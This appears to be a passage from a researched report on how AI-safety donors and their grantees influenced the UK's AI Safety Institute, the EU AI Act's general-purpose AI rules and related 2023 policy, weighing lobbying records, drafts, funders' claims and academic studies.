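Clark already worked at an AI company when he and Whittlestone proposed in 2021 that governments should monitor AI. About two weeks after Hogarth's appointment, he returned to the subject in *What should the UK's £100 million Foundation Model Taskforce do?* (Clark, 2023). He suggested that officials question companies' models and judge the results for themselves. They could also load freely available models, such as Meta's LLaMa, onto government computers to see whether people could misuse the models. He imagined the government allowing a company to release a new model only if government experts could first evaluate it for a particular misuse. The institute that opened in November could not block a release, so on this point Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, had described something stronger than the government created.

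Officials had part of the idea as well. In the white paper, they planned a central unit to monitor risks across the economy, with computer scientists who understood the technology in depth, but they did not say that the unit would test models. The government had also copied the taskforce's form, a small team with its own budget and direct access to the prime minister, from its COVID-19 vaccine taskforce.

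In the taskforce's September progress report, Hogarth argued that tests needed a "neutral third party", because companies would otherwise be "marking their own homework". Sunak used the homework phrase in his Royal Society speech the next month. The phrase is common in British politics, so its use does not show who wrote the speech, but by then the prime minister was making the taskforce's case.

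The companies had already promised to give the taskforce deep access to their models. Without that promise, the taskforce, which had no legal powers, could have tested only publicly available models. By the autumn of 2023, then, several groups wanted government testing, and the idea is unlikely to have come only from funded researchers. The researchers' clearest contribution was their experience of testing models.

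### The partners and the summit preparations

The taskforce named four partners on 7 September. Politico reported that effective altruist donors had funded three of them.

| Partner | Work announced in September | Known money from AI safety donors |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Evals | Assess risks slightly beyond those of existing models | About $6 million to its parent organisation, including the FTX money |
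| Center for AI Safety | Connect the taskforce with other scientists | $5.16 million from Open Philanthropy |
| Collective Intelligence Project | Develop tests of frontier models' social effects | A grant of FTX money when it started |
| Trail of Bits | Study frontier AI and cybersecurity | None reported |

The Collective Intelligence Project does not fit well with the claim that donors steered the taskforce towards extinction risk. This non-profit designs ways for the public to help govern new technology, and its two founders joined the taskforce on secondment to work on AI's social effects. It had links to effective altruism, since one founder had asked the movement for money and expertise that year. But its work for the taskforce was close to what critics of the movement wanted the government to do.

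The taskforce also planned to work with Redwood Research and with Jeff Alstott and Christopher Mouton at RAND. Alstott therefore advised on frontier AI in Britain while he was making proposals in Washington, which is a documented connection between the British and American decisions. RAND received Open Philanthropy's money throughout this period.

techUK's *First Progress Report Towards Ambitions of the AI Safety Institute*, from a British technology trade body, has a longer list of nine partners. The additions are Redwood, RAND, Gryphon Scientific, Advai and Faculty. At least four of the nine had received money from AI safety donors. Faculty, an AI company, had a different kind of connection: its chief executive had praised the taskforce in the April press release, and Hogarth had invested in it.

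CLTR also had a part in preparing the summit. According to its August memo, Whittlestone was already informally advising several teams in the science department and was arranging a secondment there for one day a week to help with AI policy before the summit. She told Politico that she had argued for more independent experts at the summit, to reduce the risk that companies would dominate it. CLTR was among the organisations that stood to gain from this, though that does not make her argument wrong.

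Luke Kemp, a researcher at CSER, thought existential risk organisations should not try to place their staff in government. He said they could not be trusted as fair scholars or regulators if they had such deep connections to the bodies they were trying to regulate.

### Politico's account and other explanations

Politico argued that government advisers sympathetic to effective altruism, together with Sunak's close contact with AI companies, had helped push existential risk up the British agenda. The headline credits "Silicon Valley doomers", but the article gives company heads a large share of the responsibility. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* cites the article while arguing more broadly that fears about existential risk have often drawn attention away from the harm that companies' control of AI already causes.

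Most of the connections Politico found date from July or later: CLTR's visit to Downing Street, Whittlestone's secondment and the partnerships. By then Sunak had announced the summit and Hogarth was running the taskforce. These links are good evidence that people from funded organisations helped carry out the policy. For the months before June, the article relies more on Hogarth's writing, the two open letters and the press coverage that followed them. Its evidence that these influenced Sunak is largely the order of events.

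The article is also unreliable about the movement's aims. It says effective altruists broadly want to pursue superintelligent AI "at all costs", but it links the movement to the Future of Life Institute's call for a pause.

Government spokespeople denied that effective altruism had much influence. Haydn Belfield, a CSER researcher who identifies as an effective altruist, told Politico that groups like his had been petitioning the government for years and that he was not sure they had become any better at it. His explanation was, "I just think the world's gotten worse." Kemp agreed that the lobbying had gone on for years, but described a definite push to get people from existential risk organisations into policy jobs.

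If both men are right, lobbying alone cannot explain why the government changed its mind in 2023. The release of ChatGPT is the obvious candidate for what else made ministers listen. CLTR's *Written evidence submitted to DSIT*, the think tank's response to the white paper, noted that "a lot has happened" since March, including greater concern about AI's risks to society. The years of lobbying could still have mattered, because they gave ministers people to call and papers to read once they were interested.

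Sunak's ambitions explain part of the change. He said in June that he wanted to make the UK the "geographical home" of global AI safety regulation. Britain had already helped to write international principles on AI in 2019, and in *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, Rachovitsa sets the summit alongside Britain's work on an international AI partnership and a Council of Europe treaty. A summit also let Sunak claim leadership without passing a law, which the Labour opposition quickly criticised. He invited China against the wishes of hawks in his own party, which suggests he cared a good deal about making the event truly international.

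Ambition alone does not explain the subject of the summit. The Lords committee had proposed a meeting on ethics in 2018, and Sunak could have held one on discrimination or jobs. The company heads had raised existential threats with him by late May. Of the people recorded as meeting him, they are the most likely direct source of the summit's emphasis on those threats. They may have taken the argument from the safety movement, but we cannot tell from the meeting how much of it Sunak heard from other people.

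In its February 2024 response to the white paper consultation, the UK government said that reports by its science department and the Government Office for Science had "laid the groundwork" for an international agreement on evaluating the science of AI safety. Those reports probably include the summit discussion paper that Christiano, among others, reviewed. They could have affected the wording agreed at Bletchley, but they came too late to affect the decision to hold a summit.

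Hogarth and Clifford had more influence over what followed. Clifford was advising ministers about the taskforce from April, before Sunak met the company heads, and may have helped choose Hogarth. He then became one of the prime minister's two representatives for the summit and vice-chair of the taskforce's advisory board, so he could coordinate the two projects. Neither man's opinions about AI depended on a grant, but when they had a few months to find researchers and tests for the summit, they went to several organisations that the AI safety donors had been funding.

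## The EU's general-purpose AI rules: successive drafts and lobbying records

The British government settled its AI policy within a few months, mostly in meetings that left little public record. The European Union spent more than two and a half years on the AI Act, and successive drafts became public. Campaigners and companies also published what they wanted, so anyone can compare their requests with the wording that followed. The record is much thinner for the last weeks of 2023, when negotiators finished the text in private.

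The European Commission proposes EU laws. The Council of the EU, which represents national governments, and the elected European Parliament each adopt a position, and representatives of all three then negotiate a single text in closed talks called trilogues. A different country chairs the Council every six months and writes its compromise drafts, so people speak of Slovenian, French and Czech versions of the Act.

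### The Commission's proposal and the first replies

The Commission's proposal of 21 April 2021 classified AI systems by their intended purpose. A company selling software to screen job applicants, for example, would have to meet the requirements for high-risk systems, which included risk management, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. But a language model that could screen applicants, translate contracts and write jokes had no single intended purpose. The proposal contained no rules for the developer of such a model, so the duties would fall on whichever company adapted it for a high-risk use.

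The Future of Life Institute published its *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* on 4 August 2021, the year Vitalik Buterin made a very large gift to the institute. According to *Literature note on Future of Life*, a summary on a Utrecht digital ethics site, the paper asked that the Act take account of the full and future risks of AI, protect fundamental rights better and encourage innovation in Europe. The institute's examples included GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that tended to associate Muslims with violence.

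Six days later CSER in Cambridge published its own reply to the Commission's consultation, *Submission of Feedback to the European Commission's Proposal for a Regulation* (Clarke, Whittlestone and colleagues, 2021). CSER welcomed the proposal but thought its list of high-risk uses was too short and would need to change as the technology did. More than a year before ChatGPT, two groups with money from AI safety donors had told the Commission that the Act might miss future systems.

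### The Slovenian text of November 2021

General-purpose AI entered the draft that autumn, on terms that helped its developers. *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021), by the European digital policy group Open Future, describes the compromise text that Slovenia circulated on 29 November. Its new Article 52a would have let a company put a general-purpose system on the market without coming under the Act. Anyone who then used the system for a regulated purpose would have become its legal provider and taken on the provider's duties. The Brussels Privacy Hub, in *How the EU Council is rewriting the AI Act*, interpreted the article as excluding all general-purpose systems.

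The Future of Life Institute plainly did not see this draft as a success, since it spent the next year and a half asking for the opposite, but a researcher who only counted mentions of general-purpose AI would record it as one. According to a progress report by the Council of the European Union, 18 member states also sent written comments before the Slovenian presidency drafted its text. Any of those governments, or a company that had lobbied one of them, could have suggested the article.

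Effective altruists who discussed the draft online at the time disagreed about it. The person who drew attention to the draft was excited that an important government was considering rules for general AI at all. Another commenter said the change would let companies avoid assessment of the systems that most needed it, but would also leave room for later rules aimed only at those systems. Someone else leaned towards approval because they thought no regulation was better than regulation designed for a different kind of product. A sceptic pointed out that the definition covered ordinary translation and image recognition, and doubted that the article had much to do with controlling superhuman machines.

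Nobody in the discussion claimed credit for the article. One participant wanted developers to check whether customers were using their models for high-risk purposes, and the Future of Life Institute later proposed this idea to the negotiators in 2023.

### The French and Czech texts of 2022

The commenter who saw room for later rules was right. On 13 May 2022 France, which had taken over the Council presidency, proposed deleting the Slovenian article. Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022) reports that three new articles, 4a to 4c, would instead cover general-purpose systems that "may be used as high risk AI systems". Their developers would have to meet some of the high-risk requirements themselves.

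The Future of Life Institute had been asking for something similar. General-purpose systems were the first of ten subjects in its *Recommendations for a Future-Proof AI Act*, published in March 2022. In May it offered complete legal wording in *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022). Under this proposal, developers would have to meet the Act's standards for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in full, and the other high-risk requirements as far as possible. They would also have to consider foreseeable misuse, keep looking for new risks and enter their systems in an EU database. An outside body would assess each system before it went on sale.

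The institute's proposed articles were also numbered 4a to 4c, but this means little because the institute probably took the numbering from the French presidency's plan. Its paper mentions that the presidency was already considering moving the Slovenian article to 4a. The institute's Article 4c set out when a company further down the supply chain would count as a provider, while the Council's 4c exempted developers from the obligations if their instructions ruled out all high-risk uses and they had no good reason to expect misuse. The Council also did not require an outside assessor.

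The main argument of the May paper is about fairness between companies, and the paper does not mention extinction. A few large American and Chinese firms build the models, hundreds of smaller European firms build products on top of them, and the smaller firms cannot inspect or repair what they have bought. The institute credited much of this argument to ALLAI, an organisation that promotes responsible AI. The Act's vocabulary is therefore weak evidence of the institute's influence, because concern for small businesses in the final text could have come from the institute, from ALLAI or from the small businesses.

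In the same paper, the institute noted that Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, had suggested a version of its definition in a draft opinion for the legal affairs committee. The institute did not claim that Voss had taken the idea from its staff.

Companies lobbied in the opposite direction. *The Dynamics of Regulatory Decision-Making* (Wang, 2025), an undergraduate thesis at Peking University, gives the fullest account of their lobbying. In June 2022 Google told Commission officials that it could accept duties to keep documentation and inform its customers, but objected to placing most of the burden on developers. In November, 23 companies and research bodies, including Microsoft, asked the Czech presidency to remove the separate section on general-purpose AI. The US government had made a similar case in an informal paper in October.

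The Council adopted its position unanimously on 6 December 2022, according to the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations* reported that general-purpose systems stayed in the Act, but the Commission would decide later what their developers had to do. Wang regards the delay as a concession to companies. It also suited the member states, which would have a say in the later decision.

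### The pause letter and the reply from Parliament

The Council voted six days after the release of ChatGPT, so Parliament was the first of the two to take the chatbot fully into account. On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest, for at least six months. The letter called on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. It also called for new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities and independent audits, which were closer than a pause to what the institute was requesting in Brussels.

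No leading company paused, but in April twelve members of the European Parliament working on the Act replied with their own open letter. They agreed that powerful AI needed urgent political attention and promised to write rules for it into the Act, though they distanced themselves from the institute's more alarming claims and did not endorse a pause. They also called on the presidents of the Commission and the United States to convene a global summit, some weeks before Rishi Sunak announced his.

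Lawmakers seldom acknowledge a campaign group's document so openly. The reply is good evidence that the letter had reached the people drafting the law, but weaker evidence that it changed their plans. Wang records that Parliament's lead negotiators suggested in February that AI which generates text without human supervision should count as high-risk. By 14 March, eight days before the pause letter, they had also proposed duties for general-purpose AI. The letter may have strengthened their position against colleagues who wanted lighter rules, as may the temporary ban on ChatGPT that Italy's privacy regulator imposed at the end of March.

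Another group asked Parliament for similar coverage that spring in a brief published by the AI Now Institute, which argued that general-purpose AI carried serious risks and that the Act must not exempt it. Its authors included Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of AI Now, Timnit Gebru and Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute, and Maximilian Gahntz of the Mozilla Foundation. More than 50 organisations and individuals signed it. They wanted the Act to cover a broad range of technologies and were concerned about the harm AI was already doing.

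Gebru was a prominent critic of the pause letter, which she thought distracted people from such harm. But her allies and the Future of Life Institute wanted the Act to have much the same scope, and the institute's papers for Brussels also used bias against Muslims as an example. Parliament could have heard the case for covering these systems even if the AI safety donors had never paid anyone to make it.

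Company lobbying peaked in March 2023, the month of the pause letter. Wang counts 67 meetings about the Act in Parliament's records for that month, including seven with the American Chamber of Commerce and four each with Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on 24 May, the day he met Sunak in London, that his company might leave Europe if it could not comply with the Act. He withdrew the threat two days later, after sharp criticism from EU politicians.

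Parliament adopted a strict position on 14 June anyway. It created a category for "foundation models", a term from researchers at Stanford University for models trained on large amounts of data and adapted to many tasks. Developers would have to use suitable training data, write extensive documentation, and show that they had identified and reduced risks through design, testing and analysis. Developers of models that generated text or images would have further duties, including disclosing the copyrighted works used in training. Parliament also dropped the Council's escape clause.

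The Future of Life Institute liked these duties but not the new category. Brakel and Uuk (2023) argued in *FLI Position Paper*, written for the trilogues that July, that a separate class would reward companies for arranging their business to stay outside it. They thought Anthropic's Claude might escape because the company then offered it only as a finished product, while GPT-4 would be covered because other firms built on it. Uuk, one of the lobbyists, also wrote a fortnightly newsletter for the institute on the Act's progress (*The EU AI Act Newsletter*).

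### Mistral, Aleph Alpha and their governments

After Parliament's vote, most of the American companies stopped arguing that the EU should leave general-purpose models alone and began arguing about which models to regulate and how. Google opposed separate tiers of rules the longest, saying in October that nobody yet had a clear way to define the tiers.

Two much smaller European companies, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, then became important. Both wanted the Act to regulate applications of AI and leave the underlying models alone. Members of Parliament registered 287 meetings on the Act in 2023. Two-thirds were with companies or trade associations, and Google and Microsoft were among the most frequent visitors. Mistral, founded that April, appears only three times, but it had access to the French government. Its shareholder and lobbyist Cédric O had been France's digital minister,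 and its representatives attended a dinner with President Emmanuel Macron. Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with members of the German federal government between June and November, including one with Chancellor Olaf Scholz.

On 9 November France, Germany and Italy told other member states that they opposed any binding rules for foundation models. Ten days later they proposed that developers follow voluntary codes of conduct instead. On 1 December the three governments were still withholding support from the compromise proposed by Spain, which held the Council presidency, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise*.

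Wang argues that Mistral and Aleph Alpha were the main reason the EU retreated from Parliament's position. He uses process tracing, which tests rival explanations by looking for the evidence that should exist if each were true, and draws on drafts, company papers, meeting records, press reports and investigations by campaign groups. He considers whether the small companies succeeded because they had privileged access to their governments, because they argued differently from the American firms, or because officials found them more believable.

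The evidence for privileged access is the strongest, since the meetings took place and the governments' position in November resembled what the companies had asked for. Wang rejects the second explanation because both large and small companies warned that strict rules would damage European competitiveness. He thinks the third is likely, since a European start-up, unlike Google, could claim to speak for Europe, but he admits he has only indirect evidence of what officials believed.

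Some of Wang's reasoning is open to question. He found few records of American companies lobbying national governments, but such meetings may have gone unrecorded. France and Germany also had their own reasons to protect domestic AI companies, and might have opposed the rules with very little prompting. Wang cites an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, under the title "Trojan horses". It argues that the start-ups and the large American companies were on the same side, which makes their separate effects harder to identify.

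The thesis also omits non-profits from its table of interested parties, which lists only EU institutions, governments and companies. It therefore cannot show whether the Future of Life Institute or AI Now helped to keep binding rules in the Act. This omission matters because the final Act regulates models directly, contrary to what Mistral and Aleph Alpha had asked for.

### The December deal and the institute's requests

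Under the compromise that negotiators reached on 8 December, every developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of open-source models are exempt from some of these requirements. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. Codes of practice set out much of the detail.

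The table compares this outcome with the main requests in Brakel and Uuk's paper.

| Request in July 2023 | In the December deal? | Who else had supported it |
|---|---|---|
| One category for foundation models, generative AI and other general-purpose AI | Yes | The Council, in its 2022 position |
| Duties in the Act itself instead of later decisions by the Commission | Mostly | Parliament |
| No escape clause for developers who rule out high-risk uses | Yes, for models | Parliament |
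| Assessment by an outside body before release | No | Parliament, in part |
| Continuing checks on customers and how they use a model | No | Microsoft and OpenAI, in some form |
| An independent EU body for AI | Partly: an AI Office inside the Commission | Parliament |

The institute got its way only where the Council or Parliament already agreed with it. It most clearly failed to secure outside assessment, which it had wanted since at least May 2022, and checks on customers. Brakel and Uuk could cite Microsoft and OpenAI in support of customer checks, but this evidently made no difference. The drafts are consistent with two explanations. The institute may have had little influence of its own, or its staff may have helped allies inside the Council and Parliament defend the binding rules in the autumn, when France, Germany and Italy wanted to remove them altogether.

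The institute did better in one respect than it had in 2021. The final Act's provisions on general-purpose AI imposed duties on its developers, whereas those in the Slovenian draft had exempted them.

### Where the 10^25 threshold came from

None of the institute's proposals from May 2022 or July 2023 contains a compute threshold. Microsoft made the first documented suggestion of one in the final negotiations. Wang reports that on 13 October 2023 the company recommended using the amount of computation to separate "advanced" foundation models, which would face stricter rules, from ordinary ones. Four days later the Spanish presidency proposed a special category for highly capable models.

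Biden signed his executive order, with its threshold of 10^26 operations, on 30 October. Three weeks later the same figure appeared in an EU compromise text. By 28 November it was in the draft that the Spanish presidency sent to member states, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). The draft presumed that a model had "high-impact capabilities" if its training had used more than 10^26 operations, and that it had a significant effect on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users had access to it. A developer whose model met either test would have two weeks to notify the Commission, and could try to argue that the model posed no systemic risk.

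EU officials most likely took the 10^26 figure from the American order. If so, RAND's advice to the White House may have affected a European draft without RAND having to lobby in Brussels. But 10^26 is a round number, and by then companies as well as funded researchers were familiar with measuring compute.

Ten days after the presidency's draft, the negotiators agreed to lower the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25. Wang mistakenly describes this as a further concession to industry; a lower threshold brings more models under the stricter rules. The new threshold covered GPT-4, by Wang's account, whereas the draft's would have covered no existing model. Wang also treats the threshold as a speed, in operations per second, when the draft counts the total operations used in training.

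This difference suggests a motive for Parliament to seek a lower threshold. It had voted in June for strict duties on models that people were already using, and its negotiators would have struggled to defend a special category that contained no models. They may have demanded the lower figure in return for accepting lighter duties. The Commission's technical staff could equally have proposed 10^25, or a campaigner could have passed the figure to a sympathetic negotiator.

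No public document names whoever proposed the lower figure, which brought GPT-4 under the stricter rules. Trilogues are informal meetings that the EU treaties do not provide for, and the public gets the agreed text but no record of who offered what.

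## What funders, grantees and scholars say about influence

The trilogues left no public record of who proposed what, but Open Philanthropy has published its own account of 2023, *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (Berger, 2024). In it, chief executive Alexander Berger wrote that grantees had "contributed" to the Bletchley summit and to Biden's executive order, and guessed at what would have happened without the funder's work. University researchers, some very critical of effective altruism, have also studied the network that Open Philanthropy's money supported.

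### Open Philanthropy's account

Berger's review covers all of Open Philanthropy's causes, so readers can compare how he described its role in each. He began by listing events in which the funder's money had played a "sometimes modest" part.

| Event in 2023 | Berger's wording | Detail he gave |
|---|---|---|
| World Health Organization recommends the R21 malaria vaccine | "Among the supporters" of the clinical trials | Money for late-stage trials |
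| US Supreme Court upholds a California farm animal welfare law | "Major supporters" of the original initiative | Help with the cost of the legal defence |
| Housing reforms in California and Washington state | Grantees "helped drive" them | Largest national funder of the movement since 2015 |
| Statement on extinction risk from AI | A grantee "made headlines" | Name of the grantee, the Center for AI Safety |
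| Bletchley summit, US executive order and a meeting of Chinese and American scientists on AI risk | Grantees "contributed" | None |

Berger named no grantee, meeting or provision in connection with the summit or the order. Other records contain possible examples, such as RAND's recommendations to the White House, but readers cannot tell which ones he meant. His list does not include the EU's AI Act.

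Berger's most specific example is the extinction statement, but Open Philanthropy has to share the credit for it. Campos and Schiff attribute the statement's news coverage largely to the signatures of the AI company heads. Open Philanthropy had also awarded the Center for AI Safety an exit grant in October 2023, five months before Berger presented the statement as a success.

Berger thought that if Open Philanthropy had never worked on AI risk, fewer people with AI experience would have been ready to help and policymakers "would have been slower to act". The first claim is easy to believe, given how few experts the British government could find in 2023. He offered no direct evidence for the second and didn't estimate the delay. His claims also cover everything the funder had done since 2015, so they don't show whether any particular grant mattered.

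If Berger is right about speed, governments might have adopted much the same policies later. A delay would have mattered more for some policies than for others. Sunak could have held a summit in another year, but the EU negotiators closed their talks on 8 December, so an idea that reached them in January would have missed the Act. Berger wrote that the extent of public interest in AI had surprised Open Philanthropy, and he didn't claim that his grantees had created that interest.

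He also answered people who thought Open Philanthropy had too much influence. He wrote that its grantees disagreed profoundly about how likely a catastrophe was and how to prevent one. He cited two studies of biological weapons by grantees. One found that language models could help people with little training to develop new pathogens, while the other, from RAND, found that current models did not increase the risk. These conflicting findings are good evidence that Open Philanthropy did not dictate results. They are a weaker answer to critics who object to the choice of subject, since both teams studied a danger that Open Philanthropy considered a priority.

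A year later Berger was less pleased with the direction of policy. In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger, 2025), he claimed no credit for the summit or for the executive order, which Trump had revoked about six weeks earlier. Annual reviews seldom repeat the previous year's successes, so this was not necessarily a retraction. His new claims about AI were narrower and easier to check. Open Philanthropy had spent about $25 million on tests of what AI agents can do, and he reported that the American and British governments were already using some of these tests.

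Berger called the year's progress on policy "disappointing". California's governor had vetoed a bill that would have made developers assess risks, the Senate's AI forums of 2023 had led to no meaningful legislation, and an organised lobby against AI safety rules had appeared. Berger admitted that he had not expected so much opposition, and wondered whether safety advocates had provoked some of it, for example with the first version of the California bill. If they did, an assessment of the network's influence that stops in December 2023 leaves out some of the opposition the network provoked.

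### Reasons to claim credit and to deny it

Open Philanthropy recommends grants, but Moskovitz and Tuna control the money, so it has to convince them. In the 2024 review, Berger wrote that Open Philanthropy aimed to roughly double its spending on catastrophic risks over the next few years, if it could find good enough projects. He pointed to new legislation, international meetings and safety institutes as signs that progress on AI was possible. He also wrote that other philanthropists were still giving little. A funder who wants a larger budget has to argue both that the work is succeeding and that it still needs money.

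Grantees who want their grants renewed have a similar reason to report success, but after Politico's articles in the autumn of 2023 they also had a reason to keep quiet. RAND, for instance, seems to have described its part in the executive order more modestly in public than in a staff meeting. Officials also have a reason to play down outside help, since few ministers or White House advisers want to look as if a think tank dictated their policies.

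Other grantees, such as the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and the Future of Life Institute, have mostly described their meetings and proposals without saying what effect these had. Their accounts help establish who met whom, but not whether the meetings changed officials' plans.

### When experts change a decision

Political scientists use the term "epistemic community" for a network of experts with recognised authority on a policy question. Its members share beliefs about how the world works, standards for judging evidence, and a policy they want governments to adopt. A standard example is the group of nuclear scientists and strategists who helped bring about the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972.

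Haydn Belfield, the Cambridge researcher who later told Politico that "the world's gotten worse", applied the idea to AI before any of the policies of 2023 existed. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, took five conditions from earlier work by Cross. Experts are more likely to persuade a government when:

- the issue is uncertain and prominent;
- they have access to decision-makers and understand them;
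- the subject is technical, with respected numbers, and their aims suit existing institutions;
- they arrive early in the process, or while it is still in the hands of technical officials;
- they are credible, and more united and certain than their opponents.

Most of these conditions held in 2023, but funders were responsible for only some of them. ChatGPT made the issue prominent, while philanthropy had paid for some of the access and for research that gave officials figures they could use. Arriving early helped more in London, where the government was still asking basic questions in March, than in Brussels, where the law was already at an advanced stage.

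Belfield treated everyone worried about AI's effects as one community, from campaigners against killer robots to researchers on algorithmic bias. By 2023 people on the AI ethics side were publicly attacking the pause letter, so this community was no longer united. The smaller AI safety network still had a common message on extinction.

*Interactive AI and Human Behavior* (2025), which records a discussion of how behavioural research could reach policymakers, attributes the safety community's success mainly to the third condition. The community's members offered tests with measurable results and practical steps that governments could add to existing rules. This is plausible and would help explain why a compute threshold spread so easily between governments. But the main example of such testing is the work of the UK's AI Safety Institute, which the discussion also counts among the community's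 successes, and tests that the institute ran after it was founded cannot explain why ministers set it up.

Cross's conditions help predict when experts will be persuasive, but a researcher would need more evidence to show that experts had changed a decision. A dated record of what officials intended before they heard the advice would help. The researcher should also show that the officials then moved towards something these experts wanted and other influential people did not, and find some sign, such as a marked-up draft or an internal memo, that the advice was the reason.

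The second of these requirements is hard to meet for 2023, because the funded network mostly failed to win the demands that best distinguish it from the industry. Several people in the network wanted an outside body to assess the most powerful models and have some power to hold them back. Biden's order did not create such a power, the British institute could not block a release, and the EU negotiators dropped outside assessment. Governments did adopt reporting and testing, but the leading companies had largely accepted those by then.

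### Academic studies of the network

The fullest study of the AI safety community's habits is "Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety" (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton. According to a summary from CITP, Princeton's centre for technology policy, they examined four activities: careers advice and web forums, forecasts of AI progress, safety research, and prize competitions. They argue that these activities sustain one another, and give the example of an imagined computer science student who reads Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in a campus group, follows the debates online, and chooses a job at a company that builds language models. In her spare time she reads safety papers on the same forums. Enough people like her in companies, universities and think tanks give the community a lasting part in debates about AI.

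In the podcast interview *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024), Ahmed said she began the work in 2022 because Sam Bankman-Fried's fortune was about to give a close-knit group far more money. She had noticed that some computer science professors treated his fund's grants like any others, using them to buy time away from teaching without asking what the donor wanted. Her account suggests that not everyone who took the money shared the donor's beliefs.

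In the same interview Ahmed called the community's influence on the media and policy "extraordinarily effective". Her study examines in detail how the community produces people and arguments, but it was not designed to measure that influence and does not examine how a minister or a White House lawyer received them. It also leaves out the AI ethics community, so readers cannot tell whether the safety network's methods were more successful than anyone else's. The article appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday* whose contributors reviewed one another's work. The editors chose this method because they felt that earlier reviewers had discouraged criticism of power in computer science.

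Later writers have nevertheless cited the study for claims about government. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which proposes a code of conduct for the field, cites it as noting the "outsized policy sway" of a relatively small group. The proposal also takes points from the study about the community's reliance on trust and reputation and the risk that everyone comes to think alike, which are closer to what Ahmed and her colleagues set out to observe.

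Jacob Metcalf, who co-edited the special issue, told Hendrix that effective altruist non-profits spent $10 million a year on congressional fellowships, and asked how many other views of AI might have reached Congress otherwise. He gave no source for the figure. It is close to the $10.9 million that Horizon received from two donor-advised funds in 2024, though Horizon also places fellows outside Congress. Answering Metcalf's question would require finding out whom the offices that took fellows would have hired or consulted instead.

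*Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, 2025) examines how effective altruists came to be regarded as experts. It compares the movement's work on tropical diseases, laboratory-grown meat and AI safety. In global health, the movement's members had to deal with doctors and officials who already had their own ways of ranking diseases. In AI safety, the members found no established field that they trusted.

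Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy changed his mind about funding work on AI risk. In 2011 he declined to recommend a grant to what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He admitted that he knew little about AI, and gave weight to the fact that few people who knew more had endorsed the institute. By 2016 he had concluded that nobody had clearly thought harder about the risks of advanced AI than Bostrom or the institute's staff. He had also concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise, which became a reason to fund the creation of one.

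If Karnofsky was right, Open Philanthropy supplied knowledge that governments later needed and could not have found elsewhere. A critic could reply that the funder had chosen who would count as an expert before any government asked. Some of the people Taillandier and colleagues interviewed had come to the subject for moral reasons. One graduate student had doubted the technical arguments but changed his mind after thinking about the welfare of future people. However, Bengio and Hinton's authority did not come from Open Philanthropy, because they had been leading AI researchers for decades before they warned about extinction.

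The AI part of the study rests on 61 interviews, 46 of them from 2016 to 2021, with people in or near the movement, so it offers much more evidence of how they saw themselves than of how governments saw them. One of its funding figures looks like a misprint. The study lists $211 million of Open Philanthropy's grants, out of a total of just over $270 million, as going to a single research centre at Berkeley. That would leave about $15 million for all other grantees besides OpenAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

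Campos and Schiff pay more attention to alliances. Drawing on published sources, they say that social ties, a shared culture, growing political interest and plenty of money helped the safety network build coalitions. They say its unusual alliance with AI companies arguably had a major effect on public debate, but that the network failed to win over AI ethics groups that had more in common with it. They describe the sector's impact as not yet fully understood but "likely to be monumental", and call for interviews and historical research.

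Despite their differences in tone, Berger and the academics all describe a small, well-connected group that had worked on AI risk for years and had unusual access when governments became interested. Berger says the group was well prepared, while Ahmed sees a closed circle with too little accountability. None of them measured how the policies would have differed without the group.

Imagining 2023 without the network means removing more than some advisers, because the same network helped to create the companies that alarmed governments. Campos and Schiff recount that Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, who became their first investor. Émile Torres, a philosopher who left the movement after ten years and now criticises it, told Hendrix that without its ideas "we almost certainly would not be talking about AGI" (artificial general intelligence). That is probably too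 strong, since Google and Microsoft had ordinary commercial reasons to develop AI. But if the network sped up AI progress by even a few years, a world without it might have had fewer experts in 2023 and less for them to warn about.

### Evidence from officials

The officials who received the network's advice are best placed to describe its effect. For *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, Nathan and Hyams (2021) interviewed civil servants and others working on emerging technologies, including people from the British government, the US Congress, the European Commission and the United Nations. Scepticism was one of the four main themes. The interviews took place before ChatGPT was released, so later researchers can use them as a baseline for studying when and why such officials changed their minds.

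*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) comes closer to a before-and-after comparison. It reports surveys of 524 local elected officials in April and May 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and 504 in May and June 2023, after it. Few of them are likely to have met a GovAI researcher or a Horizon fellow. If their opinions moved in the same direction as federal policymakers', that would suggest the news changed minds without much help from advisers. But these county, city and township officials had no part in writing Biden's order, and a general concern about AI would not have led them to its threshold of 10^26 operations.

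Interviews with the officials who wrote the policies could fill some of the gap, especially if researchers asked whom they would have called if the funded experts had not existed. Researchers would still need to check the officials' memories against dated drafts, because a politician may sincerely praise advice that matched an existing plan, as with the Nunn-Lugar Act.

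## Other causes, and countries without the same funded networks

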